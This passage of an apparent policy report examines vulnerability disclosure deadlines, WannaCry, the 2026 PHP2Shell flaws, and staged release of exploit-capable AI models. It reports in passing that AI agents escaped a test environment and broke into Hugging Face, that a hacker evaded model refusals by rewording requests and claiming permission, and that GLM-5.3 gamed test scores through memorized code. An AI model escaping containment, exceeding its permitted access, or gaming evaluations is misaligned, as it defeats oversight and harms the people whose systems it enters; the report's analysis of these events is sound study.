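| --- | --- | --- |
| Time allowed for a fix | 90 days | 45 days |
| If the maker misses it | Publishes the details, fixed or not | Publishes the details, fixed or not |
| Extra time | 14 days if a fix is close | Case by case, for example when a fix changes the core of an operating system |
| If attackers already use the flaw | 7 days, or 10 at most | Usually shorter than 45 days |
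| If the maker fixes it in time | Publishes the details 30 days after the fix | No fixed waiting period after the fix |

In an example from Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a maker publishes a fix on day 47 and the team publishes the details 30 days later, on day 77, so that users have time to install the fix. Willis (2021), announcing the change for Project Zero, also wanted makers to fix flaws faster.

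CERT/CC adopted its 45-day rule in October 2000 (CERT/CC, 2000). Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, objected in GovTech that "the bad guys don't need 45 days". CERT/CC answers in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* that large organizations already find 45 days hard to meet, so a shorter deadline would not help. It adds that withholding flaws until a fix exists would not work either, because the people who found them would get frustrated and publish everything themselves.

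The two organizations disagree about who should learn of a flaw early. CERT/CC tells trusted people who can help with the repair, and sometimes the operators of critical infrastructure. Project Zero usually refuses to tell anyone except the maker, because it has seen early sharing lead to leaks and slower fixes.

A published fix may take a long time to reach users. For example, a graphics chip maker may repair its driver, while the phone makers that use the driver take months to pass the repair on. Willis (2025) describes this delay and announces a trial meant to shorten it. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, Project Zero now publishes the maker, the product and the deadline, but no technical details, so that companies that use the product in their own know a fix is coming.

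### Whether deadlines speed up repair

Economists have studied the disclosure of software flaws since the early 2000s. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, by Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu (2008), models a software maker that bears only part of its customers' losses from an attack. The maker therefore takes longer to fix a flaw than is best for society, and the threat of publication makes it work faster. In the model, the best policy is usually a limited period of secrecy, because immediate publication would expose customers before a fix existed.

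The main empirical test is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), by Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Telang and Yubao Yang. They took flaws recorded by CERT/CC and by SecurityFocus, a security website, and estimated how likely a maker was to release a fix on a given day if it had not already done so. Once the public knew about the flaw, that likelihood rose by a factor of nearly two and a half. For example, a maker with a 1 percent chance of releasing a fix on any given day would take 100 days on average, while one with a 2.5 percent chance would take 40.

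These flaws were not randomly assigned to secrecy or publication, so some of the difference may come from the kind of flaw that becomes public early. The study also measured the effect of publication, whereas a deadline only threatens it. Still, software makers have a reason to respond to that threat. Telang and Sunil Wattal (2007) examined 147 flaw announcements and found that the maker's share price fell by about 0.6 percent on average.

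Project Zero's records fit the economists' result. Since February 2015, makers have fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 within the grace period, leaving 60 that the team published without a fix. One maker responded 40 percent faster over seven years. These figures run to July 2025 and have no comparison group. Makers may also take a famous team's reports more seriously than a stranger's.

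Google Project Zero's 2026 tracker suggests that the deadlines still work even though AI has greatly increased the number of reports. By November 3, makers had fixed 57 of the flaws reported this year, 54 of them within 90 days, and the median fix took 42 days. Six more flaws had passed their deadlines without a fix, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products.

### Why a fix gives away the flaw

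Anyone who has the versions of a program from before and after a fix can compare them and work out what the flaw was. Makers of closed software hide their source code, but a skilled analyst can make the same comparison on the finished program. Project Zero therefore treats a public change to source code as roughly equal to publishing the flaw, even when the maker has not labeled the change as a security fix. The team also publishes its own details soon after a fix, on the grounds that attackers will do the analysis anyway and most defenders won't.

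In a 2006 study, Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Telang counted attacks on decoy computers, which researchers leave open to attack to watch what happens. When a software maker fixed a flaw that the public had not known about, attacks on it spiked and then declined. When the flaw was already public, fixing it reduced attacks.

### Fifty-nine days in 2017

The US National Security Agency knew for more than five years about a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files between computers, according to the Washington Post. The agency kept the flaw secret and used it to gather intelligence. It warned Microsoft after learning that someone had stolen its tools.

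| Date in 2017 | Event | Days since the fix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 14 | Microsoft publishes a fix | 0 |
| April 14 | A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers publishes the NSA's tool for attacking the flaw | 31 |
| May 12 | WannaCry spreads worldwide | 59 |
| June 27 | NotPetya spreads from Ukraine | 105 |

WannaCry was *ransomware*, a program that scrambles a victim's files and demands payment, and it spread from one unpatched computer to the next without anyone opening a file. Europol, the European police agency, estimated that it hit 200,000 victims in 150 countries within days. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, kept it from spreading further when he registered a web address he found in its code, which turned out to switch it off.

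Almost all the infected machines that the security firm Kaspersky saw ran Windows 7, for which a free fix had been available since March. There had also been plenty of warning, as some scans in late April had found a backdoor from the same leak on more than 100,000 computers.

Britain's National Audit Office investigated how the attack affected the National Health Service. The service's digital agency had told hospitals on March 17 and April 28 to install the fix, but the attack still disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital and other health trusts in England. The service canceled an estimated 19,000 appointments. Every infected organization was running a version of Windows that was unpatched or too old to receive updates. The agency could advise trusts but not force them to act, and all 88 trusts it had inspected before the attack had failed its security assessment. The government later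 put the cost at £92 million. Estimates of the damage worldwide run from hundreds of millions of dollars to about $4 billion.

Microsoft had also prepared a fix for Windows XP, which it had stopped supporting in 2014, but gave it only to customers who paid for extended support. It released the fix to everyone after WannaCry began spreading.

NotPetya did more damage than WannaCry with fewer infections. The United States and Britain blamed Russia's military for the attack, which began with a tampered update to a Ukrainian tax program. Defenders had by then had 105 days to install the fix, and had seen from WannaCry what could happen if they didn't. But NotPetya also collected passwords from the machines it infected and used them to enter others, so one unpatched computer could endanger a network of patched ones. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal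 computers, which took about ten days. It could rebuild its user accounts only because a power cut in Ghana had disconnected one server that held a copy. The White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

Installing the March fix would have stopped WannaCry. To withstand NotPetya, organizations also needed segmented networks and offline backups, which take longer to set up than an update takes to install. A year after WannaCry, the security company Avast found that 29 percent of the Windows computers it checked still lacked the fix.

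### Exploits in hours

WannaCry's 59 days were typical of the time. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, in which attackers took a month or more after disclosure to exploit 16 of 25 flaws. The time to exploitation was already falling before AI models could write exploits. Mandiant's average was 63 days in 2018 and 2019, 32 days in 2021 and 2022, and 5 days in 2023. These averages cover only the small minority of flaws that somebody exploited, so they are a poor guide to ordinary flaws.

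AI has cut the part of this time that depended on experts. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview built an exploit from a Firefox fix in under an hour, as described earlier. A simpler step comes first, which is to make the program crash in the way the fix was meant to prevent. This proves that the attacker has found the flaw. Mythos Preview did this for 14 of the 18 Firefox fixes, 13 of them within 40 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, did it for two, and Opus 4.8 for 11. Turning a crash into a working exploit was much harder for these models, and Opus 4.8 did it only twice.

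Hiding the source code helped Microsoft less than one might expect. Mythos Preview caused the intended crash for 18 of 21 Windows flaws, including 13 of the 14 that Microsoft had rated as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Many organizations use such ratings to decide which fixes can wait.

Xiao and colleagues compared these times with the schedule of Microsoft's automatic update service for businesses, which is probably faster than most. The service typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90 percent of a company's machines and forces a restart on day 11. The model would have finished all eight of its Windows exploits before any of those machines received the fix. The flaws only let someone who already had access to a machine gain full control of it, so an attacker would have needed another way in.

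These results weaken Project Zero's argument, in guidance last updated in July 2025, that publishing a few unfixed flaws barely helps attackers. Project Zero reasons that turning a report into a working attack takes so much skill that anyone who could do it could also find flaws themselves. That was reasonable when few people had the skill. If a few thousand dollars and a model can replace it, a published report is much more useful to people who could never have found the flaw.

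The private part of the routine depends on another assumption, that outsiders will not find the same flaw before the deadline. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated in 2017 that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of a set of secret flaws each year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris put rediscovery at 15 to 20 percent a year. At 5.7 percent a year, the chance of rediscovery within 90 days is about 1.4 percent, and at 20 percent it is about 5.4 percent, so a 90-day secret was fairly safe. But suppose many people run AI models on the same program and one of them finds a given flaw after two weeks on average. The chance that somebody else has it within 45 days is then

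1 − e^(−45/14),

or about 96 percent. Nobody has measured the present rate, and it must vary a great deal between programs.

Attackers have made more use of flaws over the same period. Hive Security (2026), a security blog, cites Verizon's 2026 finding that 31 percent of breaches began with attackers exploiting a flaw, more than began any other way.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Krebs (2026) reported in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* that nearly 70 percent of websites needed an update to fix two flaws in the programming language PHP. Under the right conditions, the flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, let an attacker take control of a web server without a password.

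A developer noticed the first signs of one of the flaws in 2024 while repairing something else, according to *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) by the PHP Foundation, which pays many of the maintainers. Nobody could find a way to exploit the flaw. Every possible repair had a drawback, such as breaking third-party add-ons, and the security team decided only by consensus, so the work stalled repeatedly over two years. The Foundation calls the delay a structural failure.

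On July 30, 2026, the security firm Calif began examining PHP in a program run by OpenAI, and on August 11 it reported a working attack. OpenAI reported the same underlying cause that day, and another security firm, Wiz, did so on August 24. Three groups had reported within two weeks a cause that the maintainers had been unable to pin down since 2024. Calif and OpenAI weren't fully independent, since Calif was working in OpenAI's program, but this is still much faster rediscovery than a few percent a year.

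The maintainers planned to publish the fix on October 22. That was 72 days after the first report, within Project Zero's limit but well past CERT/CC's usual one, though CERT/CC extends its deadline for hard repairs like this one. Two days before the planned release, the flaws' reference numbers appeared online, and people immediately began hunting for the flaws themselves. The maintainers moved the release up to 14:00 UTC on October 21 and told users to get ready, without saying what was wrong.

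Two of the companies that knew about the flaws then made the situation worse. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) reports that Calif accidentally published a video of the attack, and that Chainguard, a software distributor given the fix early so it could prepare, released it more than six hours ahead of everyone else. Attackers could study the fix before other users could install it. Project Zero refuses to share reports in order to avoid this sort of leak.

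Someone may have known about the flaw even earlier. Amazon found that an attacker had tried the exploit on one of its decoy computers on October 17, four days before the release, according to a post quoted in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026). Amazon could not tell how the attacker had learned of the flaw.

Many organizations limited access to their websites or closed them until they had installed the fix. Britain took more than 30 government services offline, and Dutch, German, Belgian and French government sites also closed for a time. TechRadar's *PHP security crisis* listed Wikipedia and the Internet Archive among the affected sites. Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for a large share of websites, began blocking the attack 11 hours before the fix came out. The hosting company DreamHost updated its whole network, which protected its customers without their having to do anything.

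Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reports that Cloudflare counted thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and millions by the next day. Hardly any worked. Thomas Caspers, vice-president of the German cyber agency BSI, said his agency had expected attackers to move much faster. One explanation is that the attack works well on a quiet test server, but on a busy one other visitors' requests keep disrupting it.

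Attackers did succeed in some places. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes 35 successful break-ins on decoy servers, which their owner had set up to be easy targets. The security company Palo Alto Networks withdrew a statement tying an attack on a European government agency to the flaws. However, researchers at the firm Dream found that someone had combined PHP2Shell with another flaw to take over 25 real servers. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports 24 compromised firewalls in four countries and links the hackers to China.

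| | Windows flaw, 2017 | PHP flaws, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How long insiders kept it private | More than 5 years | 71 days from the first report of an attack |
| Warning that a fix was coming | None to the public | About a day |
| First known attempt, relative to the fix | Uncertain, since the NSA had long used it | 4 days before |
| Reliable attack tool in public hands | 31 days after the fix | None by late October |
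| Known victims | About 200,000 within days | About 25 servers |

Defenders reacted much faster in 2026, but they also faced a weaker attack. The Shadow Brokers had published a reliable tool, which the people behind WannaCry and NotPetya built into self-spreading programs. Nobody had released a comparably reliable tool for PHP by late October. SC Media UK notes that the security firm Trail of Bits had built a private exploit, which its chief executive said worked on ordinary servers under load. If someone had published that exploit on October 21, websites that updated slowly might have fared much worse. The episode is good evidence that large hosts and filtering companies can protect many sites within hours, but it is poor evidence about what happens when a reliable exploit is public on the first day.

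Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. Closing a government website for a day was probably sensible, because on October 21 officials had reason to expect working attacks within hours. Monthly closures would be harder to justify, and they might happen. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, reports that a related flaw became public two days after the October release and that the maintainers were still preparing the fix on November 19. Later that day they released fixes for seven critical flaws (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). One of these fixes was needed because an October repair had been incomplete.

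The maintainers are also short of time. Between July 1 and mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were wrong, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. AI helps the team sort reports, but a person works on every fix. Some websites cannot use the fixes. Wiz found that at least one of the two flaws affects every version of PHP from the past decade. *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (Greig, 2026) quotes the maintainers' reminder that version 8.1 and older no longer receive updates. Sites running those versions go without updates, as Windows XP users did before WannaCry.

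### Export controls on intrusion software

Governments have also tried to contain attack tools. The Wassenaar Arrangement, then a group of 41 countries that coordinated export controls on arms and on civilian goods with military uses, added "intrusion software" to its lists in December 2013. Researchers had shown that companies such as Gamma Group in Britain and Hacking Team in Italy were selling spying programs to governments that used them against journalists and dissidents. The new rules covered the systems that create, deliver or control such programs, and the technical knowledge needed to develop them, but not the programs themselves.

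Security researchers objected that they use the same knowledge. To prove that a flaw is real, a researcher often has to build a small exploit and send it to the maker, who may be abroad. Sergey Bratus and colleagues argued in 2014 that the definition described techniques found in ordinary security tools. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version in May 2015, it received more than 260 comments, almost all critical. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of export licenses. That year, the legal difficulties created by the controls led HP to withdraw its sponsorship of a contest in Japan where researchers demonstrate new flaws and then report them to the makers.

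The United States dropped its proposal and went back to renegotiate. In December 2017, the Wassenaar countries agreed that the controls on technical knowledge would not apply to reporting flaws or responding to attacks. The US put its own version into force in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision.

The European Union began applying the controls at the end of 2014, with mixed results. Italy gave Hacking Team a broad export license. In July 2015 someone broke into the company and published its files, which showed that its customers had included Sudan. Italy withdrew the license the next year. The controls do not cover every seller. Israel, home to the spyware company NSO Group, is outside the arrangement and makes its own licensing decisions. Nobody has measured how many sales the controls prevented.

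Licensing can restrain a company that sells openly to governments that cannot build their own tools, but not a government that builds its own or people who steal them, as happened with the tool behind WannaCry. Most of the licensing burden fell on people trying to report flaws, until the 2017 revision lifted much of it. If a sale is refused a license in 2026, the buyer may still be able to get some of what the seller offered by using an AI model and a published fix.

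## Claude Mythos Preview and the open models that followed it in 2026

When Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations in April 2026, it deliberately created an adaptation buffer. The buffer ended about five months later, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open model that built exploits almost as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic published figures on how people used that time, including how much they repaired.

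### Who got the model

Anthropic announced the restricted release on April 7 in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The project's 11 partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, which volunteers often maintain.

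By then the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Anthropic did not plan to offer this model to everyone, but it hoped to release models of similar ability once it had safeguards that could detect and block dangerous uses.

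On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including operators of power, water, health and communications systems (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

About 200 organizations had the model by the summer. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, so well under 1 percent of them had this one. The protection reached further than that, because a repair to Windows or Firefox reaches everyone who installs it. But a hospital outside the program could not search its own systems with the model. It had to wait for its suppliers to find and fix their flaws before it could install the fixes.

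### The order of June 12

In the middle of this period, the US government separately restricted two newer Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026), the government used an export control directive to make Anthropic suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The government did not order a general shutdown, but Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

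The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on AI. The firm advises companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. Officials lifted the restriction at the end of June.

The directive restricted access by nationality, while Project Glasswing granted it according to what users needed to protect. The directive therefore treated a foreign power company the same as a foreign criminal, and American defenders also lost access to the two models for more than two weeks. This was containment without staged access, and it used up part of the time defenders had.

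### Z.ai's two weeks

On August 14 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. An AI governance researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said this was, to their knowledge, the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified delaying an open release on safety grounds. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) also reports that Z.ai screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the training stays with the model when someone downloads it, and that person can undo the training. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or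 used the weights.

August 28, two weeks after August 14, was 143 days after Anthropic's announcement. CAISI was describing GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model by September 17, so the buffer lasted 163 days at most. The organizations that joined Project Glasswing in June had about 87 days, slightly less than the 90 days that people who find a software flaw commonly give the maker to fix it. On June 2, Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai announced one about ten weeks later.

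*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by giving its predecessor, GLM-5.2, much more practice in simulated workspaces, including exercises in finding flaws. The model's ability to build exploits improved even more than its ability to find flaws, which the company had not intended. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so another developer with enough computing power and skill could have done something similar. Toner had warned that a new technique might suddenly make public models better at hacking. GLM-5.3 is a mild case of this, since it needed no new base model but did need a large training effort.

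The three companies with the best-known hacking models all used staged access in 2026, but they did not all keep control of the model.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Z.ai |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who gets the strongest hacking functions | Glasswing members first; since October, security professionals who qualify for one of three tiers | Organizations that register | Selected partners and verified users |
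| Public weights | No | No | Yes, after about two weeks |
| Can the company cut off a user? | Yes | Yes | Only on its own service |

In June, during the buffer, OpenAI made GPT-5.5-Cyber, its model for security work, more permissive and more capable, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). KrASIA, in *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*, calls Z.ai's scheme for its most sensitive functions "trusted access". Vetted users had a useful head start only until the weights came out, when anyone with suitable computers could run the model without registering.

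Restrictions on the closed models also slowed some defenders. AI agents from OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face tried to use leading American models in its investigation, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so it used GLM-5.2 instead.

### How close the models are

Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic tested how well GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview build exploits. In 410 attempts each, GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times (12 percent) and Mythos Preview 56 times (14 percent), a difference small enough that chance could easily produce it. Both models usually failed, but an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent and each succeeded at GLM-5.3's rate, ten attempts would produce at least one success about 73 percent of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because some targets may be too hard for the model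 however often it tries.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains if customers and governments think the Chinese model is dangerous. But it had little commercial reason to say that a rival's free model nearly matched its own, so the exploit results seem fairly credible. Its comparison of safeguards deserves more caution because Fasano and colleagues chose the techniques used to test them. Those simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, and never got past those of the Claude models. The comparison also matters less for attackers who run their own copy of GLM-5.3.

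Two outside testers, CAISI (on September 17) and the security research company Irregular, concluded that GLM-5.3 was the strongest open model for hacking. Irregular ran it through 13 simulated attacks, each with several dependent stages. Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once. Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025. That suggests open models lag closed ones by about eight months on long attacks, compared with about five on building exploits. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

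Irregular also found that some test scores may be unreliable. In separate tests, it had inserted flaws into open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that GLM-5.3 had memorized in training contributed to about 80 percent of the successful attempts that the researchers examined. A model that has memorized the original code can find the flaw by comparing the two versions. Memorization would help much less with real software, because the memorized copy would normally contain the same flaw. Irregular had seen closed models do this too, so it may not change the ranking much.

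Z.ai's own figures suggest that GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview but not with the newest closed models. On CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent and Mythos 5 scored 83.8 percent. On ExploitBench, which tests exploits against hardened software, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0 percent. According to the *GLM-5.3* documentation, ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, so GLM-5.3's score does not mean that more than half of its exploits worked. CyberGym is probably less useful for measuring the gap because scores are now so high that one model has little room to stand out. They have risen from under 20 percent to over 85 percent since early 2025, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

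Open models improved abruptly over the summer. In July the American and British evaluators tested Kimi K3, then among the best open models, on the 41 tasks in ExploitBench. It never achieved the most severe outcome, running code of its choice on the target, while the best closed models, with safeguards off, did so on 20 tasks on average. The next month GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent, compared with 32.2 percent for Kimi K3. A policymaker who saw only the July results might reasonably have expected more time to prepare.

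Epoch AI's staff used GLM-5.3 to make a web page that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it with Firefox, even if they didn't click on anything. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, points out that a criminal would still have to get people to visit the page.

### What defenders repaired

Anthropic gave early results on May 22 in an update also called *Project Glasswing* (2026). Its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. One update from Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

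Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco often repair their own products without announcing every flaw, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 10,000 flaws they have fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) makes this point against critics who judge the whole program by its public record. That record covers only the open-source software that Anthropic scanned itself, more than 1,000 projects by May.

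In that part of the program, Mythos Preview flags a possible flaw. A security firm or Anthropic then reproduces it, judges how serious it is and checks whether a fix already exists. Anthropic next sends a report to the software's maintainers, who design and publish a patch. People have to do much of the work at each step, and the number of flaws that get through falls sharply. The following counts come from Anthropic's public dashboard and ledger, as reported by Anthropic, the Cloud Security Alliance, Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), and EconoTimes's *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) and *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

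| | May 22 | Late August | November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possible flaws | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside reviewers | 1,752 (high or critical only) | 5,008 | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,500 | 5,087 |
| Confirmed as patched | 97 | 421 | 629 |

The August figures show roughly what this part of the program had achieved by the end of the buffer, since Z.ai was due to release its weights at about that time. Reviewers had confirmed about 91 percent of the flaws they checked. If the unchecked ones were real at the same rate, Mythos Preview had found nearly 24,000 real flaws in open-source software, and maintainers had patched fewer than 2 percent of them. Many of these flaws may be minor, and most attackers would not know where to look, but anyone with a comparable model could now search the same public code.

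Patching remained slow after the buffer ended. Confirmed patches rose by 208 between late August and November, or about three a day if the later count dates from the start of November. About 4,450 reported flaws still had no confirmed patch. At three a day, maintainers would need about four years to fix them, even if Anthropic reported nothing new. This is probably an overestimate, because Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers publish without a security notice, and maintainers will decide that some reports need no fix.

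At the start of November, the security company VulnCheck found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, its detailed list of findings. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the company calculated that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes. Garrity, who works at VulnCheck, had earlier noticed that the ledger showed 202 fixes when the dashboard showed 421. He suspects that Anthropic compiled the ledger with AI and reviewed it too little. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, so it is not neutral, but the inconsistency is in Anthropic's own records.

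The quality of the reports is also in dispute. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while maintainers gave 51.3 percent those ratings. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data transfer program curl, received five reports and confirmed one vulnerability. Another report described an ordinary bug, and three were wrong. By November the ledger listed 1,654 findings as duplicates, up from two in the previous count. Someone else may have reported some of these flaws while they were waiting in Anthropic's queue.

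Bruce Schneier was harsher after the May update. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, on his site Schneier on Security, he rejected the idea that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws, and complained that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding details. Mozilla's results are some evidence against him, although its engineers may have searched harder the second time. If other models could already find many of the same flaws, the restriction protected less than Anthropic suggested. Mythos Preview's clearest lead was in turning flaws into working exploits, where Anthropic's older models usually failed.

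Fixing flaws went much faster where one company owned the code. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy, to patch over 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own software. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Volunteer maintainers were already short of time, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in use of Mythos Preview and gave $4 million in cash to open-source groups. Partners could use the model to find flaws and write patches, but someone still had to check and accept each patch.

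Anthropic said that human review had limited it to checking about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. It has since tried to ease that bottleneck with OSS Scanner, a free service launched in October that scans open-source projects whose maintainers sign up. VulnCheck objects that the service shifts the checking to maintainers, and notes that curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Anthropic also plans to start a 30-day disclosure period for high- and critical-severity flaws in January 2027. A shorter deadline makes sense now that outsiders can find the same flaws, but it gives overloaded maintainers even less time.

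### After the open release

The operator behind the 395 break-ins at the end of August, described earlier, used an open-weight model to help exploit flaws in PaperCut, a print-management program. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for a few days at most by then, so it would be wrong to blame that model without more evidence.

Criminals had also succeeded with closed models. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker of modest skill who used two older ones, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies, telling them he had permission for the work. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he got past each refusal by rewording the request. Uren concludes that a model often cannot tell a criminal from a security tester without knowing who the user is. This supports staged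 access, which checks users in advance, over relying on refusals alone.

*Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, published in November by the French technology site Clubic, reports that the public catalog of flaws had gained more than 100,000 entries that year by the middle of the month, and that VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4 percent, so the number of exploited flaws also roughly doubled, to about 1,400. The increase in recorded flaws is partly good news, because defenders can fix only the flaws that someone has found.

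VulnCheck could attribute 442 entries in the catalog to Anthropic, about 0.5 percent of the year's total. Attackers had exploited two of them, a lower rate than for flaws in general. This is consistent with owners repairing these flaws before attackers learn of them, but many of the entries are recent, and attackers may exploit more of them later.

In October, the PHP flaws and a serious flaw in GitLab, a widely used service for developing software, became public close together, and some people began to call the month "Black October". But defenders working in OpenAI's program had reported the PHP flaws, so at least those flaws might have become public without GLM-5.3.

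### Whether an open Mythos would have been "fine"

The lack of a visible disaster led people to argue about whether the restriction had been necessary. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, argued in early autumn that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought there would have been more attacks, but that the leak would have sped up an existing trend without creating a new kind of danger. His main evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level and had been public for over a month, with little sign that much had changed.

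Lambert was answering strong warnings. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model. Anthropic wrote that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz predicted "chaos", because attackers would get previously unknown exploits for almost all software. Lambert considers this last warning more reasonable, but thinks the chaos has so far affected only people who run large digital services.

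Warnings continued after the first open models arrived. Three days after Z.ai's announcement, Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, which also competes with Z.ai, wrote that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Joshua Saxe had argued, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, that a weaker model could matter more if criminals could run it privately. He thought no single task holds criminal groups back, so a private assistant that helps with many tasks could change how they work even if it isn't the best at any of them.

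Lambert partly revised his position on October 30. He stood by most of his argument, but was nervous about it and noted that he was not a security expert. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how everyone maintains software. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had described the danger as a period of instability. When some critics told him that nobody serious had predicted a true disaster, he replied that what matters is how people, including officials, understood the warnings.

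Even after the revision, his evidence has a weakness, because GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had worked with Mythos Preview for nearly five months. By then Mozilla had fixed its 271 flaws, other partners had found thousands more, and many organizations had begun to patch faster. A quiet September shows how the world coped with an open model after that preparation. It is much weaker evidence of how the world would have coped in April, when partners had used Mythos Preview for only a few weeks and had fixed far fewer flaws.

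However, the public repair record supports Lambert on one point. Maintainers had patched only 421 of the open-source flaws by late August, so those repairs cannot explain much of the calm. If the buffer prevented serious harm, most of the benefit probably came from the partners' unpublished fixes. Alternatively, attackers may have been slow to adopt the new model, or something other than building exploits may have been holding them back. Nobody has the data to distinguish between these explanations.

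A month is also a short time to judge by. WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft's fix, and the attackers had a ready-made tool for the last 28 of those days. Intruders may stay hidden in a network for months, and companies don't always report break-ins. Lambert was right that Wiblin and others had made a testable prediction, but it concerned a leak that never happened.

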